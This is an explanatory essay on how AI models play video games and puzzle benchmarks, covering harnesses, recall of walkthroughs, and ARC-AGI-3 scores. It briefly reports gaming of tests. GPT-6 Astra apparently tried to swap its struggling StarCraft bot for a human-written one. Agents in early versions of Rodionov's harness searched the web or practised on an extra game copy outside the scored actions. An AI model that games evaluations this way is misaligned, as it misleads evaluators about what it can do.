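The simplest remedy is to pause the game while the model thinks, as CozyBlaze did for Portal. The run then doesn't test whether the model can decide in time. Pausing may also make the game easier for the model than for people, who have to play at full speed. Robot simulations often have the same problem. *FoveaWAM* (2026) points out that two tests advance the simulated scene only after the robot's control software has chosen its next actions. If the software takes 200 milliseconds, a rolling ball in the simulation stays still during that time, while a real one would have moved 18 centimetres.

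Faster models keep the game running, but they usually reason less well. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, is a decision model, which returns a structured choice instead of free text. On Realtime-Bench, Jev 1.13 responded in under a second but succeeded in all three attempts on only 8% of the tasks. Jev and two other models with a fixed amount of reasoning almost never failed by thinking too long, but they had the highest share of failures from misjudging whether to act, at 26.1%.

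A slower model can help a fast one recover from mistakes or dead ends. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reports that Jev finished the game in under a week by picking from lists of choices, with coaching from Claude Opus 5 when it got stuck. This division of work suits the earlier calculation because the fast model takes most of the steps and the slow one is needed only to raise *r*. But such a run doesn't test whether the fast model can recover by itself, and whoever writes the lists of choices has already done some of the thinking.

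The remaining remedy is to have an ordinary program handle the fast reactions. The model might decide every few seconds that the ship should stay on the left and attack the largest enemy, while code dodges and shoots on every frame. Or the model can write the whole game-playing program in advance, as in Murphy's experiments. It then doesn't need quick reactions, and if the program reads positions from the game's memory, the model doesn't need to see the screen either, so the game tests only its strategy and programming.

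A model may even skip the programming if it can get code from somebody else. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had its own bot (a program that plays automatically) in a match of StarCraft, a strategy game in which both sides build armies and fight in real time. The bot struggled, and Astra tried to replace it with one that a person had written, according to *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026).

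## Can models play games they have not read about?

Even without borrowing a program or searching the web, a model can get help from what people have written about a game. Fans have been writing about Pokémon Red and its remakes for almost thirty years, and models' training data includes complete walkthroughs that explain where to go next, whom to talk to and how to beat each boss. Using such facts instead of working them out during play is called training-data recall. A model that finishes a famous game may have learned it while playing or followed a plan from its training data.

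### Oak's Parcel

Anthropic published no code for Claude Fable 5's FireRed run, so Hu built a harness from public descriptions of Anthropic's earlier harnesses (*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*). Hu chose the harder option wherever the descriptions left something open. For example, Hu allowed no retries and kept the emulator running while Fable 5 was thinking, although the latter matters little in Pokémon. The game text was in Chinese because Hu owned a fan translation.

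Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. The run ended at its limit of 2,000 turns and a total cost of $73.50, with the character on Route 3, on the way to the Mt. Moon cave. Hu concluded that finishing the game now depended on budget rather than capability, but one badge isn't enough to establish that. Claude Opus 4.6 also made fast progress through Pokémon Red before getting stuck at Victory Road for months.

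Hu read the summaries of the model's reasoning while preparing the logs for publication. At turn 78, just after choosing Bulbasaur as its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the rival would pick Charmander and challenge it to a battle. After the battle, it planned to go north to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" at the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. The rival picked Charmander on the next turn. The parcel first came up in the game at turn 219, when a shop clerk handed it over.

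The note is better evidence than anything the model wrote about its own thinking, because it names an item that had never been on the screen, and that name must have come from training. On Route 3, Fable 5 recognised an opponent by his famous line about shorts and wrote that it was trying to recall his team, but that sentence may not describe what the network was really doing. Fable 5 also used English place names throughout its notes, including "Viridian" 304 times, although the screen showed them in Chinese, which suggests that it knew these names from training too.

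Hu had tried to prevent this by instructing the model not to rely on its knowledge of Pokémon games and to trust only the screenshot and its notes. Fable 5 arguably followed the wording of the instructions, since it waited for the screen to confirm its predictions. But an instruction can't remove knowledge from a model's weights, and a model that ignored everything it had learned wouldn't be able to recognise a health bar.

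Recall seems to have helped mainly with the overall route. Fable 5 knew which town to visit and what to fetch there, but a player can't work out from this which tiles are open. It had beaten the trainers in Viridian Forest by turn 679 and didn't reach the next city until turn 1,381, though it also caught a Pikachu in between.

For comparison, Hu ran Fable 5 on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal. In 763 turns and three attempts from the beginning, it never got past the first route. It identified roughly where to go and correctly inferred that the character can jump down ledges but not climb them, yet it couldn't find the way through. Hu attributes this to a less detailed memory of Crystal, and argues that vision can't be the cause because both games were in Chinese. But Crystal has a smaller screen than FireRed, so it may have been harder to see. Crystal is also a poor example of an unknown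 game, because people have written a great deal about it.

### A game from January 2026

About a month later, Hu tried a game that Fable 5 had probably never read about. Pokémon Team Rocket Edition is a fan-made game that came out in Spanish in January 2026, and Hu again used a Chinese translation. The player joins Team Rocket, the criminal organisation that players fight in the official games. *The Brave Wanderer* compares this run with the FireRed run, which had the same model, harness and limit of 2,000 turns:

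| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | First badge, partway along Route 3 | Middle of the first mission |
| Time a person would need to get there | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Tokens generated | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Mentions of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated screenshots | 8% | 11% |

Fable 5 got about a third as far, measured by Hu's estimate of human playing time, while generating 80% more tokens. But it did learn. After losing to another recruit, it wrote a battle plan in its notes, trained its team and won the rematch. It worked out that the character could surf on light blue water but not dark blue, and it kept a list of dead ends.

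Finding its way was much harder for Fable 5. At turn 456, the character stood in front of a building that the model described as similar to a Pokémon Center, and then walked on. At turn 1,570, the model noted an errand that would take it to the Pokémon Center on that island. It went back to the Team Rocket base instead, and near the end of the run it was still guessing in its notes where the Pokémon Center might be. Hu concludes that the main obstacle is turning a series of pictures into a map. Fable 5's notes included a map in a notation it had invented, but the map covered only a few rooms.

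This comparison can't isolate the effect of recall, because the two games have different maps. Hu says the Team Rocket game starts in a warehouse maze that is much harder than FireRed's first town. The estimate of human playing time corrects for this only roughly. Each game also had only one run, and Hu expects that a repeat could be much faster or slower.

The fan-made game is also partly familiar. Its menus and battles work as in other Pokémon games, and Team Rocket's base is a building from FireRed. Fable 5 remembered that the original had doors with passwords, but it didn't know the new story or most of the maps. For the next experiment, Hu plans to rearrange the geography of FireRed itself. The graphics and rules would stay the same, but the model's memory of the map would mislead it.

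### Games with no instructions

In a Pokémon game with a new map, a model can still use prior knowledge, such as what a battle is and that badges are worth winning. In ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, the model doesn't have this kind of knowledge either. At launch, the harness gave the model the instruction "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and an explanation of how to submit an action. The model had to experiment to find out what the actions did and what counted as winning.

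ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of 135 games made by an in-house studio. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games, uses another 55 to test leading models, and reserves the last 55 for a competition. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Nothing changes between actions, so the player has unlimited time to think. Every game has at least six levels, and the first is an easy introduction to the basic mechanics.

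The designers tried to ensure that prior knowledge would be of little use. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures such as keys and flowers, and green doesn't mean "go". Players can rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and some objects pursue goals. The designers also checked that the games differed from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as separate solutions combined.

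Almost 500 members of the public tested candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. They had never seen the games and received no instructions. ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two of the people who tried it, usually about ten, finished every level.

### How the score works

ARC Prize scores action efficiency, or how few actions a player needs compared with a human reference. The reference for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle numbers if an even number of people did. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this was too sensitive to luck, because an early choice in one level could rule out the shortest solution before the player had any way of knowing.

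If *h* is the human reference and *a* is the number of actions the model took, the paper gives the score for a completed level as

*S* = min(1.15, *h* ÷ *a*)²

A level that the model doesn't complete scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with *n* levels, level *l* has a weight of *l* ÷ (1 + 2 + … + *n*). The game's score is the weighted sum of its level scores, capped at the combined weight of the levels the model completed. The final result is the average over all games.

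Suppose five people complete level 4 of a six-level game in 22, 26, 30, 41 and 58 actions. The reference is 30. A model that takes 45 actions scores

*S* = (30 ÷ 45)² ≈ 0.44

The level counts for 4 ÷ 21, or about 19%, of the game's score, so the model earns 0.44 × 19%, or about 8.5 percentage points. Without squaring, it would earn 12.7. ARC Prize stops a model that reaches five times the human reference, here 150 actions. By then, completing the level would earn only 4% of its full value anyway.

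As printed, the formula lets a level score reach 1.15², or 132%, while the rest of the paper and ARC Prize's scoring documentation limit it to 115%. The discrepancy affects only levels that a model finishes faster than the human reference, and no game can score more than 100% in total.

The weights make low scores difficult to interpret. A model that matched people on the first level of every six-level game but never completed a second level would score 4.8%. A score below 1% therefore means that a model hardly ever gets past the introduction, though it may still be able to do some things in these games.

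When ARC Prize launched the test, it reported that humans could solve 100% of the games and that leading models scored below 1%. These figures measure different things. The 100% means that at least two people finished each game. In the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. momom2, a LessWrong user, called the comparison "basically p-hacking", partly because squaring the ratio further lowers the score of any player who falls short of the reference. That accusation goes too far, since ARC Prize published the scoring rules. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% under the rules for models, and momom2's rough estimate is 40% to 80%. Even so, the average person was far ahead of every model in March 2026.

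### What GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 got wrong

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three recurring errors.

The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what the action was for. In a game called cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to copy a pattern shown in the corner. By its sixth action, Opus 4.7 had identified that one action rotated the container and another used the paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it, and it scored zero.

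Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban, and spent actions testing rules from those games. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at bricks, but the game was about combining keys. Recall from training data helped Fable 5 in FireRed because what it remembered was true of that game, but in ARC-AGI-3 a slight visual resemblance led models to recall a whole set of rules that didn't apply.

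The third error was winning a level with a wrong explanation of how the game worked. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleported its character. The theory was wrong, but the level was easy enough to win anyway. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines. Because the first win had seemed to confirm the theory, Opus 4.7 kept a version of it and clicked on the targets to fill them.

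The two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory and acted on it, even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and sometimes named the correct one, but didn't commit to it. In a game based on reflection, GPT-5.5 noticed the mirror effect and then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

ARC Prize doesn't say how often each error occurred. The reasoning attributed to GPT-5.5 comes from special runs, because the model returned no reasoning in the scored ones. The harness also discarded the models' private reasoning after every action, which may have been part of the problem.

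### From 0.5% to 62.7%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Two weeks after GPT-5.6 came out, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that the model completed five public games that no model had beaten before. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

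All of these results come from ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. Around the time of the Opus 4.8 test, ARC Prize rewrote the instructions to encourage models to leave themselves notes, which may have helped later models. Each score also comes from a single run. But neither the new instructions nor variation between runs could account for an increase from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months.

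Astra's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned. It scored 62.7% at the maximum reasoning setting, 38.6% at medium and 17.5% at low. With reasoning switched off it scored 35.2%, and it is hard to explain why this was better than the low setting. The maximum setting was also the cheapest, at $26,098 for the whole test, while the run without reasoning cost $49,791. This is probably because a model that understands a game needs fewer actions, and so fewer calls, to finish it.

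Newer models have scored higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2, all in November 2026. The list doesn't include which harness these models used, and its figure for GPT-6 comes from a more helpful harness.

### Rules in shorthand

The terse notes that Astra wrote during these games look almost like formulas. In s5i5, a game with coloured mechanisms that change length, one of its plans reads:

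`extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`

The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours. The plan is to lengthen the colour-8 mechanism to 3 cells, pull the colour-10 mechanism back to 2, and then shorten the colour-8 mechanism to 1. Another note gives the cell to click for each operation. Together, the two notes connect actions to effects and effects to a goal, which Opus 4.7 failed to do with the paint container. Astra can also use them to check its rule, which is wrong if the colour-8 mechanism isn't 3 cells long after the first step.

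Opus 5 had done something similar in July. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers hadn't seen a model do before. However, understanding a game may lead to good notation rather than the other way around, and ARC Prize didn't test Astra without its shorthand.

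ARC Prize also measured how many actions Astra needed under its best conditions, with a harness that kept its reasoning and compacted long histories. At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model works out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they eventually won.

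The number of actions measures how much experience a player needs, but not how much thought. A model can reason through dozens of possible moves, and only the one it makes counts as an action. People can plan ahead too, but they had about 20 minutes per game and received a bonus for each game they finished, not for using fewer actions. The models didn't know how they would be scored either. Astra cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it.

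### How new are the new games?

Astra's results are strong evidence that a model can learn rules it hasn't read about. The games in the scored set aren't public, their designers avoided existing games, and players must combine several newly learned rules to beat the later levels.

A model may still have practised on similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes this happened with its two previous tests. When Gemini 3 Deep Think took ARC-AGI-2, its reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. The test's data files use these numbers, but the prompt hadn't mentioned them. Laboratories could likewise produce many games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train models on them.

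There is some evidence of this for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Guanghan Ning keeps a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and was level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning considers these results consistent with training on the genre. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one weak result could be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. There are too few results to rule out either explanation. A model trained on the genre would still have something to learn in each new game, but its skill might not extend far beyond puzzles of this kind.

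The games themselves could also leak, because ARC Prize has to send them to the companies' servers to test a model. It bars the companies from storing them, and it compares scores on the public and hidden games to check for overfitting. That comparison is hard to interpret, because ARC Prize calls the hidden games harder in its paper and easier in its testing policy.

A more basic limit, as ARC Prize points out, is that ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic and closed-ended. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so the model can learn what an action does there by trying it once. If chance were involved, it would have to repeat the action and estimate probabilities. Every level also has a fixed goal, and the game confirms success by moving on to the next level. The model receives the grid as text, so it doesn't have to interpret a picture.

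The Team Rocket game was harder in several of these respects. Fable 5 saw only a small part of the map at a time, had to read it from screenshots, and could walk for hundreds of turns without any sign that it was going the wrong way. Hu's runs don't show how Astra would do in that game, because Fable 5 is an older model and, according to The Decoder, Anthropic's Fable-class models scored only around 20% on ARC-AGI-3.

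Slay the Spire 2, a card game with a large element of chance, is a test somewhere between these two. It came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended, and the researcher Ethan Mollick showed the model completing one of the game's randomised daily challenges. But the game is a sequel to a popular one, so the model may have started with a good idea of the rules.

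## How much of a result belongs to the model and how much to the harness?

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model wrote. ARC Prize also ran the same model on the same hidden games with a second harness, and its best score was 99.9%.

### Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize calls the first of these the Standard harness. The second, the Provider Adapter harness, uses the memory features that a model's maker designed for it. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from earlier turns and compacts long histories. These are the scores at each reasoning setting, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

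| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

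The two best scores come from different rows. The second harness added 36 points at the maximum setting and 80 at the low setting. Each score is from a single run, but chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large in all six rows.

The Provider Adapter harness was also cheaper at every setting. On the public and hidden games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, presumably because a model that keeps its conclusions doesn't have to work them out again.

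The bottom row is puzzling because the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, when there should be little private reasoning to keep. Compaction, or some other difference in how the harness builds the history, probably accounts for most of that gain. ARC Prize's results don't separate the effects of compaction and retained reasoning.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the two sets of games

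OpenAI had turned on the same two features, retained reasoning and compaction, for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Its ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

The 7.8% is Sol's leaderboard score on the hidden games, but OpenAI measured the 38.3% on the 25 public ones. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, so the settings multiplied its score by 2.9, not the 4.9 we get by comparing scores from different games. This is still a large effect, and the model generated only a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also finished all six levels of a public game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

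The mismatch matters more for the claim that Sol had overtaken Claude Opus 5, because Opus 5's 30.2% is a score on the hidden games. With the official harness, Sol's score on the hidden games was about 0.58 times its score on the public ones. If that ratio also held with OpenAI's settings, Sol would get about 22% on the hidden games, still behind Opus 5. There is no strong reason to expect the ratio to hold, but the published figures don't show which model was ahead. Sol's score also comes from its maximum reasoning setting, while Opus 5's comes from high, the only setting that ARC Prize had time to test.

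### Perfect scores on the public games

NVIDIA reached 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games using Opus 5 and a harness called Agentic Variation Operators (AVO). NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up programs that run on its chips. In that work, the agent reads existing code, forms a hypothesis, makes a change, tests it on real hardware and revises it. NVIDIA then adapted this design to the games. The 70-point difference from Opus 5's official score can't all be credited to AVO, because the two scores also came from different games.

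Another harness, PRO-LONG, keeps the full history in a log outside the conversation and retrieves only the relevant parts. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, used this method in its own harness. According to its post *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the agent wrote 734 scripts while playing 25 games. According to the same post, two more specialised harnesses, Schema and WorldModeler, scored about the same as PRO-LONG but used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many billed tokens. When several harnesses score this close to the maximum, their costs distinguish them better than their scores.

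ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG. In tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It later added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. But Astra wrote the tools itself, so it deserves more credit for them than a model does for a pathfinder that an engineer wrote beforehand.

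### The leaderboard in late 2026

ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to label each ARC-AGI-3 result with its harness, but its summary list has no harness column. The last column below gives the harness where other ARC Prize publications make it clear.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not listed |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not listed |
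| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not listed |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not listed |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% | Not listed |
| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% | Not listed |
| September 21 | Grok 4.7 | 10.05% | Not listed |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 99.95% | Provider Adapter |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% | Standard |

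OpenAI's models improved greatly in eight weeks, from 7.8% to 62.7% when tested with the same Standard harness. The score column shows a larger increase, from 8% to 100%, but much of the additional gain came from changing the harness.

### Testing the parts separately

A harness usually combines several kinds of help, so comparing whole harnesses doesn't show which kind mattered. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tested two kinds separately. Its perception module gives the model a text table of the board taken from the game's own data, with entries such as "Box at (2,3)". Its memory module supplies recent states and actions, along with written lessons from earlier failures.

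The table shows some of the results, averaged over three runs. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make a level unsolvable with one wrong push.

| Model and game | Neither | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sokoban | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sokoban | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o, Sokoban | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2048 | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
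| GPT-4o, 2048 | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 2048 | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |

The perception module greatly helped Gemini in Sokoban but made no difference for GPT-4o, which apparently couldn't plan the pushes even when it was given the position of every object. For Claude, using both modules raised the score by more than the sum of their separate gains, though scores varied enough between runs that this may be chance.

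In the game 2048, the memory module more than doubled Llama's score. But a player who moves at random scores about 100, so the module mostly raised Llama and GPT-4o from well below chance to roughly chance. OpenAI's o3 also wrote the lessons in the memory module, whichever model was playing. Some of Llama's gain may therefore come from o3, a much stronger player, rather than from Llama or the harness in the ordinary sense.

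These models are old, and Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, ran a similar test with newer ones. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 played the public ARC-AGI-3 games through Codex, with four versions of a harness:

- The textual version requires the model to keep a written description of how the game works.
- The executable version also requires a program that simulates the game and another that plans moves.
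- The simplification version adds regular prompts to replace special cases in that code with general rules.
- The verification version adds programs that replay every recorded action in the simulation and compare each predicted screen with the real one, cell by cell.

In all four, the model could use files and run Python if it wanted to. Each score below is an average over 25 games, with one attempt per game:

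| Model and reasoning setting | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

In these results, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 added 18 to 32 points, depending on the version and the reasoning setting. The verification version scored highest in every row, beating the textual version by 2 to 13 points. Requiring a simulation without the other additions raised the score in one row and lowered it in three.

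But comparing only these four versions can make the harness look less important than it is, because they have a lot in common. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in ARC Prize's official test and at least 51% with each of Rodionov's versions. The official test used different games, and GPT-5.5 may have learned about the public ones in training, since they came out before it did. Even so, much of the gap probably comes from the continuing conversation, saved files and ability to run code that all four versions share.

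Stronger models also seem to need fewer harness features. At its maximum reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every public level with the textual version, using 41% fewer actions than the human reference. The verification version still scored higher and let Sol finish every level at a lower reasoning setting.

A harness can also help in ways that its builder didn't intend. In Rodionov's early development versions, an agent could find out the game's real name, search the web, or start a second copy of the game to practise in without using scored actions. Rodionov blocked these routes and used no results from the versions that had them.

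### The PokéAgent Challenge

In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the model's contribution from the harness's in Pokémon Emerald, from the start of the game to the first gym leader. They describe each system by the information it gives the model, its tools, its memory, its feedback on past actions and any extra training. The game runs in real time, so the player loses time by thinking slowly.

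First, five models played in the same harness. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also finished, but took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. An average human player needed 1 hour 22 minutes. Because the clock never stops, these times partly measure how quickly each company's servers respond.

When tested without a harness, leading models achieved "effectively 0%" of the task. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI had tools for reading the game state and finding routes, but they also failed to stay on course over thousands of decisions and often made false assumptions about their progress. The same kind of harness worked very well for Rodionov's puzzle games, so how well a harness works depends on the task. The models tested here were also older, and newer ones might do better.

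In the accompanying 2025 competition, a team called Deepest finished in 2 hours 4 minutes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 20 minutes faster than the newer Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness. Deepest's harness made up for the older model by supplying human knowledge of the game. It included a guidebook with advice for each stage, such as which first Pokémon to choose against the gym leader, and reference pictures of buildings that are hard to recognise.

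The winning team, Heatz, took 40 minutes, and the language model made most of its contribution before the winning run began. It divided the task into subgoals and wrote a script for each, and the team then used the scripts to train a neural network that played the game.

Karten and colleagues conclude that their results reflect "the joint capability of model + harness". They are right, but testing models with the same harness still shows how they differ under those conditions. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) measured how many frames models took to win the first badge in Pokémon Blue. Opus 5 took 160,021, GPT-5.6 Sol 283,474 and Grok 4.6 477,140, while the human record is about 40,435. All three models won the badge, so a test that recorded only success would have rated them equally.

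### Jev and the prepared choices

Jev's run of Pokémon Red, which it finished with coaching from Claude Opus 5, is an extreme case of a harness doing part of the player's work. According to Downing, Jev only had to pick from lists of choices.

A harness can make navigation much easier by offering a list of destinations. Suppose the right destination is twelve steps away and there is only one route. A player who presses four direction buttons at random has a 1 in 4¹² chance, or about 1 in 17 million, of walking it without a mistake. If the harness offers five destinations and walks to whichever one the player picks, a random choice is right one time in five.

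Jev presumably chose much better than chance, but finishing the game doesn't show by how much. The most informative comparison would be a program that picks at random from the same lists, with the same coaching. If that program also finished the game, but more slowly, most of the credit would belong to whoever wrote the lists. Giving Jev single buttons and no coach would test how much it can do alone.

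### Why the gains don't add up

It is tempting to ask what percentage of a score belongs to the harness. An invented example shows why this usually has no answer. Suppose a model solves a puzzle only if it reads the screen correctly and then plans correctly. Model A reads 20% of screens correctly and plans well 90% of the time. Model B reads 80% correctly and plans well 70% of the time. One harness sends screenshots, and the other sends a perfect description in text, so that reading never fails. Multiplying the two probabilities gives:

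| | Screenshots | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18% | 90% |
| Model B | 56% | 70% |

The text harness adds 72 points for A and only 14 for B, because B could already read most screens. It also reverses their ranking, since B plays better than A with screenshots but worse with text.

Suppose a team starts with A and screenshots, at 18%, and ends with B and text, at 70%, a gain of 52 points. If the team changes the harness first, the score rises by 72 points, then falls by 20 when B replaces A. If it changes the model first, the score rises by 38 points, then by another 14 when text replaces screenshots. The harness therefore accounts for either 138% or 27% of the gain, depending only on the order of the changes.

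Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value from game theory does, gives 43 points to the harness and 9 to the model. This split applies only to these two models and two harnesses, and a third harness would give a different one.

The split also depends on the order of the changes in Astra's scores, where reasoning effort takes the place of the second model. Going from low effort in the Standard harness to maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness raises the score by 81 points. Effort accounts for 0.6 of those points if the harness changes first, and 45 if effort changes first. Part of the reason is that no score can exceed 100%, so the first change leaves less room for the second.

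### What should a test hold fixed?

ARC Prize wants a minimal harness that is the same for every model. It believes that a future artificial general intelligence should succeed with such a harness, and a common interface makes it easier to compare companies. But identical conditions may not suit every model equally well. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards this reasoning puts them in a situation they weren't trained for.

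OpenAI therefore recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products, ChatGPT and Codex. This test is more useful for someone deciding whether to use a model. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support its argument. However, the test compares whole products, so a company could move ahead by improving its memory software without changing its model.

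In *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Julian Bradshaw raises a concern about specialised tools, arguing that if Pokémon is to be a good test of models' ability, they should "manage it mostly on their own". When Google's Logan Kilpatrick announced in 2025 that Gemini had more badges than any other model, he added that the next best model had used a different harness. People often drop such caveats when they repeat a result.

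Few projects have met Bradshaw's standard. Hu examined nine for *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, and only one gave the model nothing but screenshots. That project had no memory and stopped after 100 turns. Hu's own harness added notes, which most people would consider general enough. The objection applies more strongly to a text map of the game or a helper for boulder puzzles, because these solve part of the game for the model.

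François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes a similar distinction. He rules out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use, including retained reasoning and compaction. He admits that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both of its harnesses.

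An early test shows why Chollet excludes custom harnesses. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The first score depended heavily on the builders' knowledge of the game, so it is a poor guide to how Opus 4.6 would do in a new one.

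Some harnesses are harder to classify. NVIDIA designed AVO for other work and then adapted it to ARC-AGI-3. Rodionov's prompts contain no rules or solutions for particular games, but he wrote them with this kind of game in mind. NVIDIA's 100% and Rodionov's near-perfect results with Sol both come from the public games, which anyone can study beforehand. Running these harnesses on games their builders have never seen would show how general they are.

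## What changes when the model controls a physical device?

A tool call that closes a robot's gripper looks just like one that presses a button in a game. But an emulator carries out every button press exactly, while a gripper reaching for a cup can slip, knock it over or close on air. The function behind the call has to get the fingers around the cup, which is often the hardest part of the task. The result therefore depends even more on what other people have built or trained than it does in a game.

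### From a goal to a motor

Suppose someone asks a robot with wheels and an arm for a can of lemonade. Control software usually divides this work into layers, each making smaller decisions more often than the layer above it. The intervals here are rough, typical values:

| Layer | Example of a decision | Time between decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Bring the lemonade | Minutes |
| Plan | Go to the fridge, then open it | Seconds |
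| Movement | Move the gripper 1 cm to the left | 1/50 to 1/10 of a second |
| Motors | Send slightly more current to the elbow | About 1/1,000 of a second |

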